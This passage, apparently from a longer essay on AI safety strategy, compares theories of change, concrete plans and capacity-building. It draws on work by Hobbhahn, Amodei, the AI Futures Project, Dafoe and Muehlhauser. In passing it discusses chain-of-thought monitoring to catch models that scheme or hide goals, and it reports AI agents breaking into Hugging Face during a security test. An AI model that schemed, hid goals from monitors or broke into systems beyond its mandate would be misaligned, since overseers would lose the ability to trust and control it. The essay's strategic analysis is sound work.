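| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A supervisor reads the model's reasoning and detects scheming before the model does any harm | What the supervisor does next, and why companies would keep the reasoning readable if hiding it made their models better |

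The third entry is the most informative because it includes a condition. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model really reached its answer, and continues to do so under the pressures of training. Researchers can test this condition, and if it is false, they will know which step in the theory failed. The entry on reverse engineering includes no such condition, even though Nanda's team abandoned that goal largely because it doubted that anyone could complete the diagram.

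Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and warns that the survey is shallow, so the gaps don't show that the researchers have failed to think about these questions. But the label "theory of change" can mislead a funder who knows the term from programme evaluation, where it would explain why a company that found a hidden goal in its model would shelve the model instead of releasing it. None of these entries mentions a company that has agreed to this.

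## Starting from tasks and actors: concrete plans

A concrete plan for chain-of-thought monitoring would specify which company will do the monitoring, when it will start, how much computing power it will use, who will read the alarms, and who may shut the model down if an alarm goes off, including outside working hours. It would also include a fallback in case the monitor misses most of the scheming that testers plant in a trial.

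People who ask for plans like this argue that nobody can carry out anything vaguer. "Companies adopt monitoring", for example, is not a task someone can sit down and do. Their second argument, that only a plan can visibly fail, is slightly overstated, because a theory of change can too. But a plan usually fails sooner, and a missed deadline shows who missed it. If very capable AI is only a year or two away, people may not have time to learn from slower failures.

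### What a plan has to contain

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, published *What's the short timeline plan?* He imagined an AI company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and promised to follow his advice, as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He wanted a good answer ready and thought nobody had published one in enough detail. His date looks less bold now, because in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

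Hobbhahn started from two minimum goals for the company. It must prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it must ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not secretly scheming. He assumed no breakthroughs in safety research, so the company would have to rely on roughly its existing tools. The most urgent measures included keeping the model's written reasoning readable, monitoring it, and tightening security. He also wanted controls that would still work if the reasoning became unreadable. Interpretability came in a second, less urgent layer. The plan has a deadline, an order of priority and a limit on delay, but no named people. Hobbhahn thought it was nowhere near sufficient.

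Hobbhahn thought the same of an earlier attempt, *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman listed goals that Anthropic or a similar company would have to meet in three phases: before AI could replace people in remote work, while such AI was doing much of the safety research, and afterwards. The goals are in order but have no dates. Hobbhahn acknowledged that Bowman had not meant the checklist as a full plan.

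Hobbhahn also wanted AI companies to publish their plans so that outsiders could criticise them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, includes companies' plans among the things it grades in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence, mostly from public documents, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in several categories. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, but no company scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level.

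A low grade could mean that a company has no plan, or that it has a good one but keeps it secret. The panel can't always tell which, though either should worry a government that has to rely on the company's planning. A high grade would show only that experts found a published plan convincing.

### The plan of 2024

Plans are easier to judge once people have tried them. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April, reconstructs the plan that its author and many colleagues were following in mid-2024. It had three steps:

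1. Buy time. AI companies would promise in advance to stop if tests found dangerous capabilities. A less attractive alternative was for one company to get many months ahead and then spend its lead on safety.
2. Build AI that can do useful research, and align or control it well enough to use it. Makeshift techniques would do, as long as they worked on models that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity.
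3. Use the AI's work to find the technical and policy solutions that superintelligence would require.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies might accept conditional promises. It also assumed that people could not solve alignment without AI's help, but could describe the problem clearly enough for AI systems to work on it.

One commenter thought this was the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure other plans could go ahead too. The correction matters for anyone using the series to judge the field, because people who wanted a moratorium never accepted the plan's first assumption.

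A plan can fail because people don't do the tasks, or because doing them doesn't bring the goal closer. The author thinks the community largely did what it had planned, so most of the disappointments are of the second kind.

| Part of the plan | Did people do it? | Result by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Get companies to promise to stop at signs of danger | Companies published policies | Most policies were looser than Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic then loosened its own |
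| Develop alignment and control techniques for current models | Yes | They kept working at higher levels of capability than some people had expected |
| Prepare ambitious research, such as mechanistic interpretability | Yes | No agenda had paid off in a big way |
| Invest in Anthropic, for research and influence | Yes | Anthropic's models were among the best, but the community had come to depend on the company |
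| Work out how to turn AI's labour into solutions | Hardly, since this step got the least effort | Little to judge |

The first row is hard to classify because the task could have been to get policies published, which people did but which gained little time, or to get companies to stop, which never happened. The blog post that proposed these policies, which the author co-wrote, described companies halting development whenever tests showed dangerous capabilities. Many of the published policies don't mention ending a model's deployment, and the author thinks Elon Musk's company xAI has plausibly broken its own policy. A plan such as "by June, three companies agree in writing to stop training if a model passes this test" would have left less room for argument about whether it was carried out.

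Other setbacks came from outside the community rather than from tasks its members had failed to do. AI progress was so fast that the author could not rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028, which hurts any plan that needs more time. The American administration that took office in 2025 opposed "AI safety" by name and antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. The plan had no good fallback for either development.

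The author's most disputed complaint is that the community has put most of its talent into Anthropic and no longer exists independently. Commenters pointed out that plenty of safety organisations have nothing to do with the company. One suggested that the real worry was whether organisations far from the leading companies could still affect the outcome. Another thought this worry was wrong for governance and public opinion but plausible for technical work, because many behaviours researchers want to study don't appear in small models.

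*Have we already lost?* still answers no, and its last part gives reasons for hope, including the American public's distrust of AI, the survival of government safety institutes, and the fact that hardly anyone building AI wants to die from it. Faster progress has also made the danger less abstract. In 2024 researchers mostly had academic demonstrations, but by April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos, because of what it could do to insecure software. The author also saw some hope in Europe's quarrels with Washington, which might make European governments more willing to act against a dangerous American project. A commenter wondered what those governments could do, and suggested that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that Taiwan uses to make AI chips.

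The technical reasons were that models' written reasoning remained fairly honest and that nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a company's work. The second reason has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A plan for a field that nobody runs

Nobody was in charge of the 2024 plan, and nobody could have set tasks and deadlines for Constellation's researchers, Anthropic and the American government. An organiser of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship took this as the starting point for a strategy published in 2026, called "Path to Victory" (the quotation marks are part of the name).

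In this strategy, a few people take responsibility for the whole problem. Everyone else chooses one thing they can do well and treats the result as something others can build on. People also admit what they are not covering, so nobody wrongly assumes someone else has dealt with it. The organiser did not want a central authority to assign the work, and thought one would probably make matters worse.

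A commenter who couldn't find a plan in "Path to Victory" posted a critique generated by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The critique described the strategy as a set of norms for how people should think about their roles. On this view, "Path to Victory" explains how plans might emerge but doesn't offer one, and someone could follow all of its advice and still not know what to do about AI risk. By contrast, a proposal to pause AI development specifies an action, which critics can examine for flaws.

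The organiser agreed that "meta-plan" was a bit more precise, but replied that the distinction between plans and meta-plans breaks down on close inspection, and that victory might depend as much on process as on details. Starting from a meta-plan might take more work but produce a better strategy.

If a concrete plan needs tasks and dates, the objection is right. "Path to Victory" sets no deadline that anyone could miss, and if it went badly, nobody could identify which step had failed. But nearly the same is true of any plan for a whole field, because a deadline means little to people who never agreed to it. At best, a field can have several concrete plans, made by different organisations, that fit together.

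Making them fit together is harder. The organiser cites a distinction between walls, which improve with every extra block, and bridges, which are useless until someone finishes them. The 2024 plan looks more like a bridge, because time and cheap AI labour are worth much less if nobody has worked out how to use them, and that step got the least effort. If people each choose the task they do best, they could easily leave such a gap again. Admitting blind spots would help only if somebody then worked on them.

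### Amodei's dated steps

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps with dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from what he calls the company's theory of change, a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing future candidates. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but objects that the standard at the "top" is woefully inadequate. Competitors who matched it would improve their safety practices but would still be racing towards superintelligence without adequate ones.

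Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had appeared in September and argued that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. It contained a three-step plan, and by the end of November people had started on parts of it:

- Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.
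- Democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. The November essay takes this further with an outline for a law.
- The United States coordinates with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The November steps are more specific. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances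 the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

This has nearly everything a plan needs: an actor, dates, staff, and a fallback if January is too early. The steps Amodei wants from Congress are less definite, and he calls them an early outline of possible legislation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they include a government power to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic can carry out only the first group of steps on its own.

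Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has carried them out. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and was going to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected a whistleblower to expose a fake pause. The evaluators inside Anthropic can check more easily, if they can see what the company's computers are doing and are free to report it.

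### Six weeks or two to three days

If Anthropic does exactly what it announced, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gave this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the day after the essay.

The figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The group can add a policy to the model and see how much sooner or later a given capability arrives. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely.

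The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, with help from the AI they already have, while the big run is on hold. The run that starts in January should then use better methods than the one planned for November. A delay of two to three days out of 42 would mean that this research recovers about 94 percent of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

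Anthropic's closest thing to a reply was a footnote in Amodei's essay, published a day earlier. Rojas reports that Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He also calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Amodei is describing how much time Anthropic loses relative to its competitors, while Lifland is describing how much time everyone gains before AI becomes dangerous. A company could fall six weeks behind its rivals and give the world almost no extra time, especially if the rivals kept going.

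In the AI Futures model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI research speeds up, because the waits add up while the pretraining delay happens only once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures model and explains that even repeated waits have a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

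The AI Futures Project favours a different policy, set out in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then move most of that power away from capabilities research. In their example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and much of the rest goes to serving customers.

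| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
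| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The runaway acceleration of AI research by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The agreement in the table does not come from three independent sources. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all belong to the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. If the model overstates how much researchers can do without a new large training run, the first estimate is much too low. The group also favours the policy that ranks highest. But it has published a version of the model that others can run with different assumptions, and it is clear even without the model that research that continues during a delay will make up for some of it.

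Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed such waits using simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days. This is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found, but Häggström meant it as a generous estimate, since it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

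### When the tasks go well and the end comes no nearer

In September, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock take that extra time as the goal and conclude that his proposals would not achieve it. If they are right, Anthropic could meet every date in its plan and Congress could pass the 60-day wait without delaying critical capabilities by even a year.

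Amodei said the six-week delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If engineers spend a week closing a route by which a spy could have stolen the weights, that week is valuable even if it postpones nothing. So is the work of the staff who changed jobs, which will continue after January. For now, Anthropic decides whether its own progress is good enough. To judge this part of the plan, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic wanted to fix and whether it did.

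Critics also disagree with Amodei about how much time would be enough. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown to achieve. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then slowly. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

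A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then look like a mistake to them. The numbers were illustrative, and the argument assumes rivals would carry on as before. People who favour stopping alone hope that such a dramatic step would alarm the public and governments enough to change what rivals do.

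Larsen and Dean don't claim that their own plan would be enough either. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they want people to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as the deal in *AI 2040*. This addresses the second kind of failure better than a longer list of tasks would, because it gives the extra year a purpose. But the plan then depends on governments that have not agreed to anything.

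Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, works from the calendar instead. He thinks that in many of the scenarios where the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to 12 months. He therefore tells most nontechnical people in AI safety to drop projects that can't pay off by then and choose one of three tasks:

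- Persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments.
- Lobby California for a law or executive order that slows them down.
- Lobby Congress or the president, if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.

The last task has a trigger, so lobbyists would know when to start it and when to do something else. Jurkovic's deadline also makes his plan unusually easy to judge. If no company or government has sharply slowed AI development by November 2027, the plan will have failed, though it may be unclear whether too few people tried or the people they lobbied would never have agreed.

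Planning around the deadline is risky because someone who gives up a five-year project to lobby Sacramento for a year will have chosen badly if very capable AI takes ten years. Jurkovic allows for some uncertainty by recommending that some technical researchers keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. He makes no similar allowance for nontechnical people whose slower projects might have had time to finish.

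## Working without a traced path to the end state

A lobbyist who takes Jurkovic's advice has to know what to ask for, and asking for the wrong thing could be worse than not lobbying at all. Several experienced people in AI safety doubt that anyone can know what to ask for long before the important decisions. They would start anyway by building skills, contacts and basic understanding, and work out the path to the end state later.

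### Blueprints and the people who adapt them

Dafoe considers international control of AI one of the most important problems in AI governance. He expects early blueprints for it to fail because the right plan depends on things nobody writing in 2020 could know: how strong governments will be at the time, what danger AI will pose, how people will perceive that danger, and which parts of AI development anyone will be able to control.

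Dafoe still thinks people should try to plan, and cites Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He says he has learned a lot from working on the problem and could apply it to whatever situation arises, though he finds most of it hard to write down.

His main example is nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and their effect on world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need global control to avoid an arms race. But Wells could not have said what a treaty should contain. When governments attempted international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations, business interest in nuclear energy and the quirks of a few powerful men.

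The most serious proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Dafoe thinks it needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a field needs experts on many global issues who can adapt what they know to a specific negotiation, and whom powerful people trust enough to include in it.

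The example supports Dafoe's view of blueprints better than his view of experts. Bush and Oppenheimer had both knowledge and access, and international control failed anyway. A better advocate than Baruch might have improved the odds, but we can't tell by how much from one failure. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was itself a blueprint, written when governments were about to negotiate. So his argument counts against plans made many years in advance, but hardly against a plan for next year.

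### A funder without agreed goals

Muehlhauser came to a similar view while making grants at Open Philanthropy. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of AI governance, and they had found very few that they agreed would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because there were more veterans.

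This made it hard to spend the money well. A funder that knows a goal is good can pay any competent person to pursue it, whatever their motives, but one that doesn't know has to look for people who share its concerns and trust them to work out later what to do. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and few of them had the right skills.

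He advised individuals to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people might make the most important decisions. He expected many of the decision-makers to be technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, or to work at the technology companies with the most computing power. Someone who had spent years earning credibility in one of these places could use that credibility once it was clearer which policies would help.

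A simplified calculation shows when this advice makes sense. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm. If helping is worth one unit, pushing for the policy now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average. Someone who waits to find out, and pushes only if the policy would help, gets 0.6 units multiplied by r, the chance that they will know the answer and be in a position to act before it is too late. Waiting is better if r is more than one third. In general, if p is the chance that the policy helps and p is at least one half, waiting is better when

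r > (2p − 1) / p

| Chance that the policy helps | How likely one must be to know the answer and be ready in time for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any chance at all |
| 60% | More than 33% |
| 75% | More than 67% |
| 90% | More than 89% |

Building capacity therefore makes most sense for people who can't tell whether a policy would help or harm, and Muehlhauser thought most intermediate goals were uncertain in this way. It makes little sense when a goal suits nearly every vision, as better security at AI companies does, so anyone who can improve that security this year should do so.

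The calculation also depends on somebody finding out which policies help. Muehlhauser said that he and several others had spent years on this question and that it wasn't clear they had made much progress. This surprised one commenter, who had seen hardly any evidence of basic steps such as listing plausible goals, writing scenarios or running tabletop exercises, and who expected this work to be fairly tractable. People have since done a good deal of it, including Rethink Priorities' survey and the AI Futures Project's scenarios, but the field still disagrees about whether to slow AI down.

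### Several theories instead of one chain

Some researchers would rather have many possible paths than wait for the right one to become clear. Nanda, looking back at his list of 20 arguments for interpretability, wrote that he went back and forth on how much to think about theories of impact day to day and how much to just do good science and pursue easy wins. Either way, he thought it better to have several theories in mind than to work backward carefully from a specific and fragile one.

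Some arithmetic supports him. If a theory has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole theory has a 33 percent chance. A researcher with five independent theories, each with a 20 percent chance, has a 67 percent chance that at least one works.

But the theories on a list like Nanda's are not independent, because many of them require interpretability tools to work on much more capable models. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the tools will work on those models, and each theory still has a 20 percent chance overall. The chance that at least one theory works then falls to 46 percent. That is still better than 33 percent. However, a researcher with five uses in mind may build a tool that isn't good enough for any of them.

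In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Ngo complained more broadly that people in alignment spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the end states they wanted, and too little reasoning forwards to find work that gives useful feedback. As an example, he asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. He thought most machine-learning researchers made the opposite mistake.

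In a later review of his own post, Segerie conceded that he had dismissed the real value of understanding how models work. He also became more sympathetic to exploratory research that might give people abilities they can't yet foresee. He kept his main point, that it is too easy to say a research agenda will help without asking how.

Since the pragmatic turn, Nanda has moved somewhat closer to Segerie's position and now works backward from a good outcome to pick projects. His team at Google DeepMind still lets exploratory projects start from a "robustly useful setting", roughly one where discoveries are likely to matter even if nobody can say in advance which ones.

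### The maze experiment

The most radical argument against aiming at a goal comes from computer science. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and had a fixed time to move. A computer program scored the networks, bred new ones from the high scorers with random changes, and repeated this for up to 250,000 trials per run. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring:

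- **Nearness:** a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal.
- **Novelty:** a robot scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. The score was the average distance to its nearest neighbours, among both current robots and an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time.
- **Chance:** every robot got a random score.

Everything else about the search was the same. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

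| Maze | Nearness | Novelty | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs each | 40 solved, after 56,334 trials on average | 40 solved, after 18,274 trials on average | 21 solved |
| Hard, 40 runs each | 3 solved | 39 solved, after 35,109 trials on average | 4 solved |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed, 100 runs each | 2 solved | 5 solved | Not reported |

In the hard maze, some dead ends run close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. Scoring robots by how close they finished to the goal favoured those stuck in dead ends over those that had started on the real route. Under novelty scoring, robots stopped earning points for finishing in a dead end once enough others had finished there, so the search moved on. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, in which people have to push their fingers together before they can pull them out.

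They found a similar effect with a two-legged robot learning to walk. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the program scored walkers on distance.

AI safety may have dead ends of this kind. AI companies' published promises to stop at signs of danger looked like a big step towards controlling the pace of AI, but they gained little time. A funder who scores every project by how much closer it seems to bring the end state could keep paying for more such promises.

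However, the experiment is evidence against rewarding apparent progress, which is different from chaining back from the goal. Someone with a map of the maze could trace the route backwards from the goal and find the detour. Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody has such a map for ambitious goals, because the intermediate steps may be impossible to work out in advance. That may well be true of AI safety, but the maze experiment can't show that it is.

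The maze experiments differ greatly from a one-time problem with a deadline. A failed robot did no harm, and even the successful novelty runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average. Humanity may get only one attempt at keeping control of AI that is more capable than people. The program also checked whether each robot had reached the goal and stopped when one had, but nobody has a comparable check for whether the risk from AI has become negligible.

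Novelty search also depended on the goal more than its name suggests. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where a robot finished, which was sensible because they wanted a robot to finish in a particular place. The maze's outer walls also helped by limiting where robots could go. Without two of those walls, robots could earn points by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze so rarely that its lead over rewarding nearness to the goal was not statistically significant. AI research has few comparable limits on exploration, and unlike a robot's new finishing positions, some new discoveries in AI are dangerous.

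A deadline alone wouldn't necessarily favour aiming at the goal, since novelty search was about three times as fast in the medium maze. But a team with a deadline can't run both methods 40 times to find out which suits its problem. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better", and suggest using it to find rough solutions and then improving those by aiming at the goal.

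### Capacity that serves either side

People can use their skills and credibility for purposes that the funders of their training didn't intend. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used to run Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and then launched Mechanize, which the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described as a company dedicated to automating all work. Someone who thinks automation will go well can see this as a good use of the pair's expertise. But a funder who had trained two forecasters in the hope of slowing AI down would have got nearly the opposite.

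Open-ended curiosity can advance AI capabilities as well as safety. One commenter objected to Ngo that it had driven most AI progress until commercial incentives took over, so encouraging more of it might make things worse. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that researchers set this aside when deep learning let them pursue results that were easier to measure. He admitted that the commenter shouldn't find this fully satisfactory, since it is easy to make history fit a theory afterwards.

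Muehlhauser's partial answer is to build capacity in people who are concerned about long-term risk. But there were so few of them that most of his AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share that concern. Shared concern may also not be enough. Many people from the safety community went to work at Anthropic, and their former colleagues still argue about whether that has made the world safer.

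A second objection is that "keeping options open" can excuse almost any project. A law degree, a podcast and a job at an AI company all build skills or contacts that might prove useful. Dafoe wanted a broad portfolio but warned against blindly funding every problem in social science and computer science. He also thought that taking more scenarios seriously made it harder to set priorities.

Muehlhauser's list of likely decision-makers provides a better test than general usefulness. People can say whose decision they hope to influence, when they expect to have that person's trust, and what would make them switch to other work, even if they don't know how the decision leads to existential security. A plan to advise a Senate committee on AI by 2028 can visibly fail, unlike a plan only to "build career capital". Google DeepMind's time limit on curiosity-driven projects provides a similar test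 for research.

### When there is less time to prepare

The third objection is that all this advice assumed people would have time to prepare. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that if crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. If every start date in that range were equally likely, someone who started in 2021 and needed ten years to become influential would have had about an 83 percent chance of being ready before crunch time began.

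The forecasts of 2026 leave much less room. They concern different milestones, so the dates in the table are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Even odds before 2029 |
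| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The same | Probably during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The first forecast had itself moved forward from late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The big change in November came mainly from an estimate by the independent evaluator METR of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that in August even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

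In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI research within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. But Erdil's timelines have shortened too. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu expected human-level AI to take about three more decades.

The important decisions probably come before full automation, so Erdil's date also leaves less time than it seems to. If crunch time lasts two to 15 years, as Muehlhauser guessed, and ends with full automation in 2040, it begins between 2025 and 2038. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, crunch time has almost certainly begun.

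Shorter timelines hurt slow ways of building capacity much more than fast ones. Suppose a student starts a ten-year path to influence now and gives the two forecasts equal weight. If the AI Futures Project is right, she will be far too late. If Erdil is right, she has perhaps a 55 percent chance of being ready before full automation. Her overall chance is about 28 percent, which is below the one-third threshold calculated above, so she should start pushing now for a policy that she thinks is only 60 percent likely to help. An official who could win a minister's trust within a year might have a 70 percent chance of being ready in time, and could reasonably wait for better evidence on the same policy.

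People who followed Muehlhauser's advice in 2021 have had five years to build credibility, and by his reasoning they should use it once crunch time arrives. Dafoe likewise wanted experts to be ready to write a plan when the time came. If the decisive years have begun, his argument against early blueprints is no longer a reason to wait. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on the need for a plan that makes sense, even though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

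Long preparation could still be useful if Erdil is right, and a forecast that changed so much between August and November could change again. The field therefore has reason to keep some people preparing for later work, particularly those who have little influence now. A senior official or an established researcher has much less reason to spend 2027 acquiring more credentials.

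## Whether a project must show its path to the end state

A student who spends ten years becoming a trusted official may do a lot of good, and so may a mathematician who proves theorems about decision-making. Their work can be worth funding without any reference to existential security. But if they or their funders also say that it makes an AI catastrophe less likely, they are claiming strategic relevance, and people in AI safety disagree about what it takes to support that claim.

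People disagree partly about whether such a claim needs a path to the end state at all. Convergence Analysis wants people to start from the end state, and Segerie wanted every research agenda to explain how it would help. Dafoe and Ngo think that for some of the most valuable work, nobody can give that explanation in advance. People also disagree about how much of the path the project must supply. Someone could insist that a path must exist, yet let the five engineers describe only the first part and leave the rest to the companies that use their inspection tool.

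### Five links

Suppose the engineers hope their tool will keep one dangerous model out of use. Five things have to happen, and the table gives an invented probability for each.

| Link | Probability, if all earlier links have held | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 0.5 | 50% |
| Developers adopt it | 0.4 | 20% |
| It finds a real problem | 0.3 | 6% |
| The developer holds back the model | 0.5 | 3% |
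| Rivals do not release an equivalent | 0.2 | 0.6% |

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The project has only about a one in 170 chance of keeping the model out of use, even though each link has at least a one in five chance of success. An engineer who thinks only about the first link will believe the project has even odds.

Each figure is conditional on the links before it. The 0.5 is the chance that a developer holds back its model after it has adopted an inspection tool and the tool has worked and found a real hidden goal. Such a developer is probably more careful than most, and it has good evidence. Someone who instead estimated how often developers in general shelve their models might write 0.1 and get a product of 0.12%, which is five times too low.

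The tool can still be a good investment even though the product of the probabilities is small. If releasing the model would carry a 10 percent risk of human extinction, a 0.6 percent chance of preventing the release gives about a one in 1,700 chance of preventing extinction. Few funders would refuse that for the price of five salaries. However, even if all five links hold, the path stops well short of an end state, because it takes only one model out of use and somebody will train another next year.

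Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its model Mythos because of its hacking ability is a recent counterpart to the last two links. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that the company released a version with safeguards in June. Amodei has since said that the company held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). So a developer will sometimes hold back a model, but here the danger was an ability that Anthropic could demonstrate, and a hidden goal might be harder to prove.

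Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos, the restricted model, roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. If progress stayed on trend, an ordinary rival would match Mythos about seven months later. The engineers' figure of 0.2 therefore means little until they say how long rivals have to hold off, since the chance might be high for three months and close to zero for three years.

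The value of a few months depends on how people use them. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, although increased spending on the search may explain much of the rise. The engineers would similarly need to explain what people would do with seven months' warning of a hidden goal.

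### Ten routes that share a bottleneck

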